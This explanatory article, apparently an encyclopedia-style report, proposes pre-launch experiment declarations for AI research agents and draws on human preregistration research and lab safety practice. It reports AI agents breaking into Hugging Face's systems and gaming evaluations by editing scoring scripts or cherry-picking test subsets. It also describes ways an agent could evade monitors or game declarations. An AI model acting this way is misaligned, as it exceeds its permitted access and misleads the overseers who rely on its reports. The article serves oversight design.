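# Experiment declarations filed by AI research agents before launch

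## What an experiment declaration is and why AI laboratories might want one

An experiment declaration is a short structured record that an AI research agent files before it runs an experiment. A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little step-by-step human direction. The agent states the experiment's purpose, expected effect on a model's capabilities, required resources and risk category. People or software can read the declaration before the experiment starts and later compare it with what ran.

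Experiment declarations borrow from preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before they see the data, and from the safety documentation that operators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power prepare for hazardous work. The two practices have different purposes, and a declaration that serves one well can be nearly useless for the other.

### The four fields

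Here is a declaration for a small experiment. It is invented, and its figures are only illustrative.

```
Experiment      dedup-0412, filed 5 October 2026, 09:14 UTC
Purpose         Find out whether removing near-duplicate problems from
                the training set makes a small model better at coding
Expected        +0.5 to +2 points on the internal coding test
capability      (now 41 of 100), 80% confidence
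effect
Resources       12 runs on 8 GPUs each, at most 900 GPU-hours in all;
                no internet access
Risk category   Low: small model, code runs in a sandbox
```

A run is one execution of code on the computing platform, so this experiment contains twelve runs. (A GPU is the kind of chip laboratories use to train models.) A real form would probably include more information, such as the code version and the name of a responsible person.

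The expected capability effect is the least familiar field. It is a forecast of how much the experiment will change a model's capabilities on a named measure. Scientists who preregister a study often predict the size of an effect for statistical reasons. In AI research this prediction also bears on safety, because laboratories run many experiments to make models more capable, and greater capability makes some of those experiments dangerous.

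Some fields are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can compare the resources line directly with the platform record, which is the data, such as metered use, that the computing platform writes and the agent does not. Anyone can score the capability forecast once someone runs the named test. The risk category depends partly on facts (which model, what network access) and partly on judgement. The platform does not record an experiment's purpose, so a reviewer can only judge whether the code that ran is a sensible way to pursue it.

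### More experiments than people can read about

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. For the median researcher, ranked by agent use, a day's model use would now cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

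Hours of agent time don't show how many experiments were run, though. On experiments, OpenAI reports only that the number per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and it gives no absolute count. The company's computing capacity also grew significantly over the period, so agents may account for only part of the rise.

Anthropic published its own figures later in September. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed that month. A second system examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about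 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If both figures hold, the agents produce somewhere between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and this channel brings people about one in every one or two million. (Researchers presumably also read some of what their own agents write.)

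All of these numbers are self-reported. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today. The only outside check concerns the speed of improvement rather than the number of experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

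Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many experiments agents start, but agents are clearly taking on more of this work. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as the company's model Claude writes it, and that once Claude can run experiments, people will need to decide which ones are worth running. It describes a project in which agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The work took place over 800 cumulative hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the project measured, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale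 models. Declarations would be most useful in work like this, because the person who sets the problem may not know which experiments the agents will run.

The case for declarations is weaker when people supervise agents closely, because a researcher who has corrected an agent twice in an afternoon already has a fair idea of what it is running. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, and over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

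Declarations can be useful even to a lab that monitors its agents, because monitors can miss the purpose of an experiment as a whole. Anthropic's software checks an action just before it takes effect, or a transcript after the event. An experiment can consist of thousands of unremarkable actions and still be one that a safety lead would have wanted to discuss beforehand, such as a training run meant to make a model better at finding software vulnerabilities. In a declaration, the agent states that intention in a few lines before launch. Because this is the agent's own account, its value depends on how much of it somebody can check.

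### Honest statistics, risk review and later investigation

People who want experiments on record before they start may be after any of three things, and each calls for a different form.

One use of declarations is to keep statistics honest. An agent that tries forty variants and reports only the one that worked has produced very weak evidence, even if every number in its report is correct. A record of all forty, made before they were run, lets a reader see this. For this use, the agent has to fix its hypothesis and analysis plan before the data come in, and the register has to include the failures. Neither approval nor a risk category is needed.

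The purpose of risk review is to decide which experiments people should look at before they start. Declarations must be filed before launch, and someone must have the power to block an experiment. For this purpose, the risk category, the resources and the expected capability effect are much more important than the analysis plan, which matters little. Since people cannot read every declaration, the fields must also make it possible to sort declarations into those that start at once, those that software checks and those that a person reads.

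A declaration can serve as a record for later investigation. If something goes wrong, investigators can use it to find out what the agent was supposed to be doing. For this purpose, nobody has to have read the declaration beforehand, but it must point to the exact runs and be impossible to alter afterwards. Even a false declaration is useful to investigators, because a deviation (a difference between the declaration and what ran) is a clue to where the trouble began. In risk review, however, a false declaration may be worse than none, because it can get a dangerous experiment past reviewers who would otherwise have stopped it.

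The aims can also conflict. Suppose an experiment needs human review if its expected capability effect is large but can start at once if the effect is small. An agent under pressure to finish quickly then has a reason to forecast a small effect, which it would not have if the forecast were used only for statistics. Publicity can cause conflict too, because a register that outsiders can search supports honest statistics, but a laboratory reviewing hazardous experiments will often want to keep the details private.

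### Proposals for registering experiments

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the proposal closest to a declaration in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a position paper mainly about the natural sciences. They want every AI scientist to enter its hypotheses in a shared repository, in a structured, machine-readable form, before it starts a simulation or an automated laboratory test. They aim to curb p-hacking, the practice of analysing data in many ways and reporting whichever gives a positive result. They expect automated loops of hypothesis and test to amplify it by orders of magnitude. They note that preregistration is mandatory in clinical trials but less accepted elsewhere because it makes extra work for research teams. For an agent, that work is only an API call, a request from one program to another, inside the experimental pipeline.

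An agent that writes its own pipeline can leave out the declaration call by mistake. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as they do, that because the call is easy to make, circumvention would be a deliberate act against scientific integrity. Only a launch gate, software that refuses to start a run without a valid declaration, would rule out accidental omissions.

Bisht and colleagues also suggest using the repository as training data. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, but the repository would preserve them. It could also help make AI-generated hypotheses more varied, which their evidence suggests is needed. They asked 12 models from four providers for new hypotheses that would extend published papers. On a set of materials-science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to an effective 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6.

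The proposal serves one of the three aims, honest statistics. It includes no forecast of a model's capabilities, no resource estimate, no risk category and no reviewer who could refuse approval. It would leave investigators a dated trail as a by-product. The repository is a recommendation, not a working system, and its proponents concede that consensus and compliance would be hard to achieve.

An earlier forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, considered a registry for human researchers in AI safety and a venue that would guarantee publication whatever the result. The proposal was also meant to keep statistics honest, particularly by countering publication bias, and to reduce duplicated work. The post concludes that this "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given the drawbacks and the likelihood of success. Some of its objections are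 weaker when agents do the filing. Writing up a null result takes an agent little effort, and a laboratory can impose a rule on its own agents without first persuading a whole research community. Other objections still apply. A failed attempt is almost no evidence against a technique unless the reader trusts the competence of whoever tried it, and that applies to agents at least as much as to people. A public register might also draw attention to hazardous lines of research, either by listing them or by leaving conspicuous gaps.

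Forum users have also suggested an ethics board for AI experiments, based on the institutional review boards that must approve research on human participants. The board would review risks mainly to the AI systems used in experiments, in case those systems have interests that count morally. It would also help people keep a reputation for dealing honestly with AI systems. A risk category in a declaration, by contrast, concerns what an experiment might do to people.

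### OpenAI's safety cases

The nearest published company practice is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.) OpenAI treats a full safety case, to the standard expected in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

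The Chinese press describes the procedure in more detail. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that the documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, evaluation and internal deployment, so that investigators can trace events afterwards. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines into effect, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the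 company had introduced.

A safety case is a long argument, made by people who answer for it, that the risk from a frontier training run is acceptable. An agent, by contrast, would file a declaration for every experiment, however small, with only a few fields that software can sort. Several senior people can study each safety case when there are only a handful of frontier runs, but they could not study all the declarations that thousands of agents would file each day.

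OpenAI has come closer to run-by-run review once, in an emergency. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. The article describes the assessment as the company's own and doesn't mention declarations from agents.

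OpenAI's experience in August is an argument for requiring declarations for small experiments as well as large ones. That month the company put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model class. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The company reads this as researchers finding other uses for idle chips, which is legitimate. But a rule that applied only to frontier runs would leave no record of the work that replaced them. OpenAI and Anthropic mention no rule requiring agents to file declarations in their published accounts of their agents' research, though their internal practice may go further.

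## What preregistration has and has not achieved among human researchers

For now, the evidence on whether declarations work has to come from human researchers who preregister their studies. Most major medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, and psychologists took up preregistration in the following decade. Registration probably makes false findings rarer when somebody enforces it. But when other researchers compared many of the registered plans with the papers that followed, they found that most authors had departed from their plans without saying so.

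### Tests and searches

A plan fixed in advance lets readers tell whether a researcher tested a prediction or searched the data for a result. A researcher who predicts that a drug will lower blood pressure, and then measures blood pressure, has tested the prediction, because the data could have shown it to be wrong. Another researcher might measure twenty things and write about the one that improved, but with that many measurements something usually improves by luck. Without a dated plan, readers can't tell which happened, because the two papers can look exactly alike.

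Many fields call a result positive, or statistically significant, if data at least that extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. (This probability is the p-value.) A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. For 20 independent tests of useless drugs, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. For an agent that tries forty useless variants of a training method, it is about 87%. (Variants usually share data, so the tests are not fully independent and the true figure is somewhat lower.)

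Readers can correct for the twenty tests only if they know about all of them, not just the one with a significant result. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by twenty and require a p-value below 0.25% from each test, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%.

Bisht and colleagues hope to curb p-hacking, in which a researcher might, for example, drop inconvenient participants, try another statistical model, or stop collecting data once the result becomes significant. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) explain that hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, means finding a pattern in the data and then presenting it as a prediction. People can do either without meaning to. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out that looking at the data can influence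 later choices even when nobody is trying to get a particular result.

When experiments are cheap, researchers can try a huge number of versions in search of a result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) deals with studies in which AI agents are the subjects, often in place of human volunteers. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen, in 2,430 versions that varied the model, the system prompt, the handling of outliers and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. By publishing only a few of these versions, a researcher could have reported that models anchor as people do, that they don't, or that they do the reverse.

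### Do registered studies report fewer positive results?

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, positive results should become rarer once it is compulsory. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a sharp drop across 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, and none of the 30 had been registered in advance. The 25 later trials were all registered on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

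Twelve of those 25 trials also reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Investigators could have claimed success in almost half of the later trials if they had been free to choose their main outcome at the end. This is the paper's strongest evidence that registration made a difference, because it doesn't depend on comparing one decade with another.

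The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence. All of the later trials had been registered and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin consider several such explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments weren't being compared with stronger alternatives. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't establish causation.

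Another problem is that many of the 25 later trials were probably already under way when their investigators registered them. According to the start years Kaplan and Irvin list, 18 of them received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registering a trial at that stage could still stop investigators from switching outcomes once they saw the results, but it was too late to shape the design.

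Psychology has a stricter form of preregistration, the registered report. Ritchie explains in *Doing science backwards* that reviewers criticise the plan before the study begins, and the journal then agrees to publish the study whatever its results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. They found positive results for the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

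Ritchie is enthusiastic about registered reports but doesn't credit them with the whole gap. Careful scientists are more likely to choose the format, and people may use it to repeat doubtful experiments, which then fail. The format also prevents both researchers from quietly altering the analysis and editors from rejecting a dull result. We can't tell from the gap how much each of these matters.

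Van den Akker and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the plan. They left out registered reports and paired 193 psychology studies that had earned a preregistration badge or prize with 193 similar studies without preregistration. In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, against 68% in the others. But the preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and 55% of them included an advance calculation of the sample size needed, against 23% of the others.

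This null result has its own problems. In the preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues scored one result for each registered hypothesis. The other studies had no list of hypotheses, so they scored nearly every result in the results section. They believe that including secondary results lowered the positive share in those studies, so the method could have hidden a real difference. People also choose whether to preregister, and those who do may already be more conscientious.

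The newest large comparison, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,006 sports science articles that 19 journals published in 2024. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of the preregistered papers and 56.7% of the others, a difference that Bennett and colleagues call negligible in size. But the hypothesis failed outright almost twice as often in the preregistered papers (28.4% against 14.8%).

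Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, write that parapsychology had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did, and that these contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles. It is hard to argue that the registered studies tested less likely hypotheses, because most scientists doubt that parapsychology has any real effect to find.

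Across these comparisons, positive results fall most when someone other than the researcher holds the plan and can act on it, and fall little or not at all when researchers only upload a plan. Differences in authors, topics and counting methods may explain part of this pattern, but studies of what researchers do with their plans suggest that enforcement matters too.

### Most departures from the plan go unreported

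*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed a reporting standard requiring authors to declare any change of outcome, and the team counted openly declared changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

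The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, which found discrepancies in a primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined the effect of the discrepancies, which favoured a significant result in half the trials.

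Psychologists did no better. Claesen and colleagues examined all the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017, and could compare 27 studies with their plans. Two studies followed the plan completely and one disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed deviation, most often in the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding participants.

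Many of the deviations look innocent. Some authors explained that reviewers had asked for changes, or that a detail had seemed too trivial to mention. Claesen and colleagues do not treat the deviations as evidence of manipulation and note that following a flawed plan exactly would be bad science.

Researchers who study preregistration also change their plans. Van den Akker and colleagues ended up with 193 pairs of studies instead of 210, Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes, and Bennett and colleagues double-checked every article instead of the planned tenth. All three teams disclosed the change. A declaration system that treated every amendment as an offence would mostly punish agents for reporting honestly.

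More recent reviews give little sign that the problem has gone away:

- In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four manuscripts, 28% of the sample, either followed the plan or disclosed every deviation.
- *Transparency in Cognitive Training Meta-analyses* covers 35 preregistered meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. When the outcomes of interest differed from the plan, authors mentioned it in 17% of cases.
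- In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis (69%) had either registered a different one or registered none.

These reviews cover different kinds of study and count different things, so their percentages can't be ranked. One hopeful sign is a review of 20 gambling studies, cited by Claesen and colleagues, in which plans became more specific and authors kept to them more closely between 2017 and 2020. Even in that review, 65% of the studies had undisclosed deviations.

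### What this means for the design of declarations

A vague plan is nearly impossible to check. Claesen and colleagues set aside seven of 38 plans that lacked basic details, such as a sample size or any statistical analysis. When a plan was loose but still usable, they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt, so a loose plan could score better than a precise one. The reviewers of the gambling studies couldn't determine adherence for 40.6% of the items they scored.

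If a laboratory scored agents on how well they kept to their declarations, they too could score well most easily by declaring very little. An agent that declares "improve coding ability" is much less likely to fall short than one that declares "+0.5 to +2 points on the internal coding test". The form therefore has to reject vague entries when the agent files them. Templates seem to help, since none of the seven plans in Claesen's sample that followed a template was set aside. Fixed names for models, datasets and tests would also help, because authors often changed their terms between plan and paper, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias".

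Making the comparison also takes time. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours for each trial, largely because they had to search for outcomes in protocols, registry entries and the text of papers. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 declarations a day (an illustrative figure) would need 1,000 to 7,000 hours of checking daily. Software will have to do most of the checking, which is possible only if the fields are machine-readable. Checkers also make mistakes. Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 assessments after hearing from the authors, so an agent or its supervisor should be able to contest a reported deviation.

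Voluntary filing leaves large gaps. None of the 19 sports science journals required preregistration for every study, and only 10% of the articles had it. Mandatory registration also leaves gaps when nobody checks compliance. NEJM Clinician summarises a study of 323 trials published in 2008, three years after most major medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. Investigators had not registered 28% of the trials, had registered 14% only after completion, and had given too little information for another 12%.

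A journal can refuse to publish a trial only after it is finished, when investigators have already spent the money and treated the patients. A laboratory with a launch gate is in a much stronger position because it can block a run before it starts.

### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Preregistration guards against false findings but not against dangerous experiments. A laboratory could preregister a training run meant to make a model better at breaking into computers, follow the plan exactly and report the results honestly. In medicine, an ethics board decides whether a trial is safe enough to start, and registration is a separate step. The evidence from human researchers therefore supports declarations as an aid to honest statistics and, to some extent, to later investigation. It gives no reason to think that reviewers would identify the hazardous experiments.

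The deviations that matter for AI experiment declarations also differ from those that matter for preregistration. Dropping four participants without reporting it can invalidate a p-value, but the equivalent in an AI experiment is unlikely to hurt anyone. Replacing a small model with a frontier one, or turning on internet access, might greatly change the risk without affecting the statistics.

Cost is another difference. Vaccaro quotes the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, who object that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because expense no longer limits how far a researcher can search for a result. On statistical grounds, Vaccaro's argument seems stronger, provided that the register records the search itself. Otherwise, an agent could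 make forty quick runs, pick the best one and file a declaration only for a final run that looks like a test.

Vaccaro's template deals with this by asking researchers to disclose pilot work and to attest that they haven't begun collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that the attestation doesn't guarantee compliance but says it raises the reputational stakes. This helps little with an agent, which has no career to damage. A laboratory could name a responsible person on each declaration, so that somebody's reputation is at stake, and could also require declarations for pilot runs.

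Easy filing also has drawbacks. Preregistration may improve human research partly because writing the plan makes people think, and van den Akker and colleagues expected preregistered studies to have larger samples for that reason. An agent that fills in the form seconds before launch, with its code already written, may not get this benefit. It could also file forty declarations, each with a different prediction, and later point to the one that came true, so reviewers would need to see how many it had filed on the same question.

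Much of what research agents do is openly a search among variants, and preregistration can accommodate that. Vaccaro's template lets researchers list every variant in advance and report them all, or set rules for how pilot results will determine their next steps. An agent could likewise declare that it will try up to forty variants, report each one and then test the best on fresh data.

In one respect, declarations should be easier to check than any clinical trial. A laboratory that runs its agents on its own computers can check the platform record to see what ran. Goldacre and colleagues could only compare one of the investigators' documents with another, and could not tell from either what had happened in the clinic.

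## Writing the declaration

The declaration below shows what a checkable entry looks like in each field, to help laboratories reject vague ones. It is an invented example with illustrative figures, and it has ten fields instead of the four in the minimal form. The agent wants to test a curriculum (an order in which a model sees its training examples) on a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model reads.

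```
Experiment       curriculum-0117, filed 9 November 2026, 10:40 UTC
                 Responsible researcher: [name]
Purpose and      Find out whether a 7-billion-parameter model learns to
hypothesis       code better when training problems go from easy to hard.
                 Prediction: the best easy-to-hard order beats random order.
Model and data   Checkpoint base-7b of 14 August 2026; dataset code-mix v3,
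                 300 million tokens per run
Planned changes  The order of the training examples, and nothing else
Number of runs   40. Stage 1: 12 easy-to-hard orders, 2 runs each (24 runs).
                 Stage 2: the best of the 12 against random order,
                 8 new runs each (16 runs).
Measure of       Stage 1: score on a separate set of practice problems.
success          Stage 2: mean score on coding suite v2 (0 to 100).
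                 A gain counts if it exceeds two standard errors.
Expected         +3 points over random order on the coding suite,
capability       80% interval -1 to +7. Random order should score about 42.
effect
Computing time   512 GPU-hours: 40 runs on 8 GPUs, at most 96 minutes each
Network and      No network access for the runs or the agent's workspace.
data access      Read: code-mix v3 and the two problem sets.
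                 Write: the experiment's own folder.
Risk category    Low. Small model; no network access; no security-exploit
                 data in code-mix v3; the laboratory's current models
                 already score above 70 on the suite.
Stopping rule    Stop at 40 runs, at 512 GPU-hours or after 3 crashes in a
                 row. Pause and tell the responsible researcher if any run
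                 scores above 52 on the coding suite.
```

### Purpose, model and planned changes

The purpose should at least state a question that the runs could answer. "Explore curriculum learning" doesn't contain one. "Curriculum learning will improve coding" is more specific but lacks a baseline, which it needs because almost any further training on code would improve on the starting checkpoint, whatever the order of the examples.

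Agents often make this mistake, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science. Software that vets an agent's hypotheses tends to check whether they are specific and tied to a measurable outcome, but it doesn't check whether the agent has identified a comparison or the result to expect if the idea is wrong. In the example, the comparison is random order, and the two scores should be about equal if the idea is wrong.

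The agent should also give the source of its idea, because a reviewer can look up a citation but can't check a claim like "this seems promising". In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent ran the design of an image-recognition model for about ten weeks. For every hypothesis, it had to cite an earlier result or state that the idea was its own extrapolation.

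"Our usual 7B model and code data" is too loose an entry for the model and data field, because laboratories revise both. Vaccaro asks for the exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and for a hash of the checkpoint if the model's weights are public. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a contest between Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the organisers recorded a hash of the dataset and the scoring program before any run began. When hashes are recorded, software can check this field without any judgement.

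"Various improvements to the training recipe" is the kind of entry to reject under planned changes. As the survey points out, an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting all at once can observe a difference but can't credit it to its own idea. *LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead people. It studies language models that pass data through the same layers more than once. Earlier work had reported that these looped models beat standard ones, but the looped models also had a different shape and different scaling. Tian and colleagues built a control that shared those other changes but reused no layers. With one common training method, the looped model cut the error measure by 6.3 units and the control cut it by 7.0, so reusing layers had no detectable benefit.

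A complete list of changes lets someone ask for a control experiment before the laboratory spends money on the run. In risk review, a reviewer or software can also compare the list with the edited code. If the agent declared a change to the order of examples but the code also opens a network connection, the comparison exposes the undeclared change.

### Runs, measures and expected effect

"Several runs" is impossible to check and tells a reader nothing about how reliable the result will be. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores, because chance enters through things like the starting values of the parameters. Tian and colleagues treat a difference between two models as noise if it is smaller than two standard errors. If both models have the same number of runs, *n*, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of *s*, the threshold is

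2 × √(s²/n + s²/n)

Suppose *s* is 2 points in the curriculum experiment. With one run for each order, the threshold is about 5.7 points, so a true gain of 3 points would usually go undetected. With eight runs for each order, the threshold falls to 2 points, and the experiment has a reasonable chance of detecting the gain. The declaration therefore allocates 16 runs to this one comparison.

A measure of success such as "better performance on coding tasks" leaves the agent free to choose the tasks afterwards. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on improving published scientific models and found severe gaming of the evaluation in 5 of 12 pilot tasks. Some agents scored their models on a favourable part of the test set, and others modified the evaluation script or invented a new protocol. The declaration should therefore name the version of the test, the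 runs that count and the size of difference that matters. Where possible, the agent shouldn't be able to edit the scoring program, as in the contest between Claude Code and Codex, where it was read-only.

Some measures also need a tolerance, which is how close a result must come to a target. Without one set in advance, an agent could call a near miss a success. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, includes a physics task in which the agent should write its tolerance into a plan before any runs. The agent must also log the attempt if it gives up.

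The example states the expected capability effect as a number, because "a modest improvement" would be vague. The interval means the agent estimates a four-in-five chance of a change between −1 and +7 points.

The forecast of 3 points is the gain over random order, which is what a statistician would want. A risk reviewer cares more about how capable the finished model will be, and training on 300 million tokens of code may raise the score in either order. So the declaration also includes the expected score for random order, about 42, which puts the new model's expected score at about 45.

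### Limits, risk and stopping

"Modest compute" could mean anything in a large laboratory. Even an exact total can mislead, because 512 GPU-hours could cover either 40 short runs or one 64-hour run on 8 GPUs, which are very different experiments. A limit on each run rules out the long one. Run lengths vary a lot in practice. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the median substantive run took about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. Agents can improve their estimates with a brief trial, as Zhong and colleagues instructed some of theirs to do. The trial is also a run, so it belongs in the declaration.

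If a declaration describes network access as "standard permissions", the reviewer has to find out what the standard is. The declaration also has to cover both the agent and its runs. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, built a system called autoresearch in which an agent repeatedly edits and retrains a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he described the agent as having internet access. The training runs may not need a connection, but a declaration that mentioned only the runs would mislead the reviewer about the agent's access.

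It also helps reviewers to know whether the platform enforces a limit or the agent has only promised to respect it. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the instructions forbade a research agent to read the folders of earlier runs, but no access controls blocked those folders. Reviewers should trust a limit like this less than one the platform enforces, such as a closed network port.

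"Low risk, because this is routine research" gives the agent's opinion of its own work. The example gives four facts, each of which a reviewer can check without knowing how the laboratory sets its categories. There is some reason to distrust agents' descriptions of their own work. Zhong and colleagues found that agents routinely presented well-established techniques as creative ideas, and one kept treating a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a breakthrough. This finding is about novelty, but an agent that misjudges how new its idea is may well misjudge its risk too.

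An agent that declares it will "stop when results are satisfactory" can keep going until it gets a good score by chance. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes an agent for aerospace control problems, has much better stopping rules. The search ends when it reaches a limit on time, runs or spending, when three proposals in a row fail, when it hits its target, or when progress levels off. "Levels off" also needs a numerical threshold, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* uses about 15 experiments without an improvement.

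Most of these rules save money. Risk review also requires a rule for results that are much better than expected. In the example, the experiment pauses at a score of 52, ten points above random order and well outside the forecast interval, because a gain that large would mean the agent had misunderstood its own experiment.

### What existing templates leave out

Vaccaro's template is thorough, but it is filled in by human researchers who study AI agents, for instance to test whether a language model bargains as people do. With an experiment declaration, the agent runs the experiment and fills in the form itself.

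Parts of the template work well for agents' declarations. Researchers must fix the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. If another language model will grade the answers, they must also fix its version and instructions. They disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. An agent that tunes a training recipe before filing should likewise report how many versions it tried.

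Other parts of the template make sense only when an AI system is the subject of the experiment, such as the exact wording of every prompt and the treatment of refusals. As Vaccaro describes it, the template has no forecast of a change in capability, no risk category and no limit on network access. These omissions are reasonable because sending questions to an existing model doesn't make it more capable, whereas a research agent may be training a new one. The template does limit tokens and running time, but mainly so that the model can't reason for longer in one condition than in another.

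Zhong and colleagues describe something closer to a declaration, because their agents do the research themselves. Their work is a research prototype from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and it doesn't show how Anthropic runs its own experiments. The agent first reviews the literature, then divides its ideas into ambitious and well-supported ones. Before running an ambitious experiment, it registers a category, the metrics, an estimated running time, a hypothesis in the form "if X, then Y, because Z", and a rationale that cites the literature review.

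In the calibration step that follows, the agent checks whether the idea would surprise an expert or is really a routine adjustment. If it is routine, the agent demotes it and looks for something bolder.

This step has the wrong aim for risk review. Zhong and colleagues call the ambitious experiments "high-risk", meaning likely to fail. The agent doesn't have to register well-supported experiments, even though a well-supported way to make a model better at hacking could be far more dangerous than one that is unlikely to work. The register has no fields for network access, danger or a range of expected effects. The running-time estimate helps with scheduling but doesn't include the number of GPUs the experiment will use.

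We also can't tell whether registration made the research better. With the full set of instructions, Claude Opus's average improvement across 20 benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's rose from 4.4% to 8.1%. But those instructions also covered finding ideas, using the hardware efficiently and doing an hourly self-check, and nobody tested the registration step alone.

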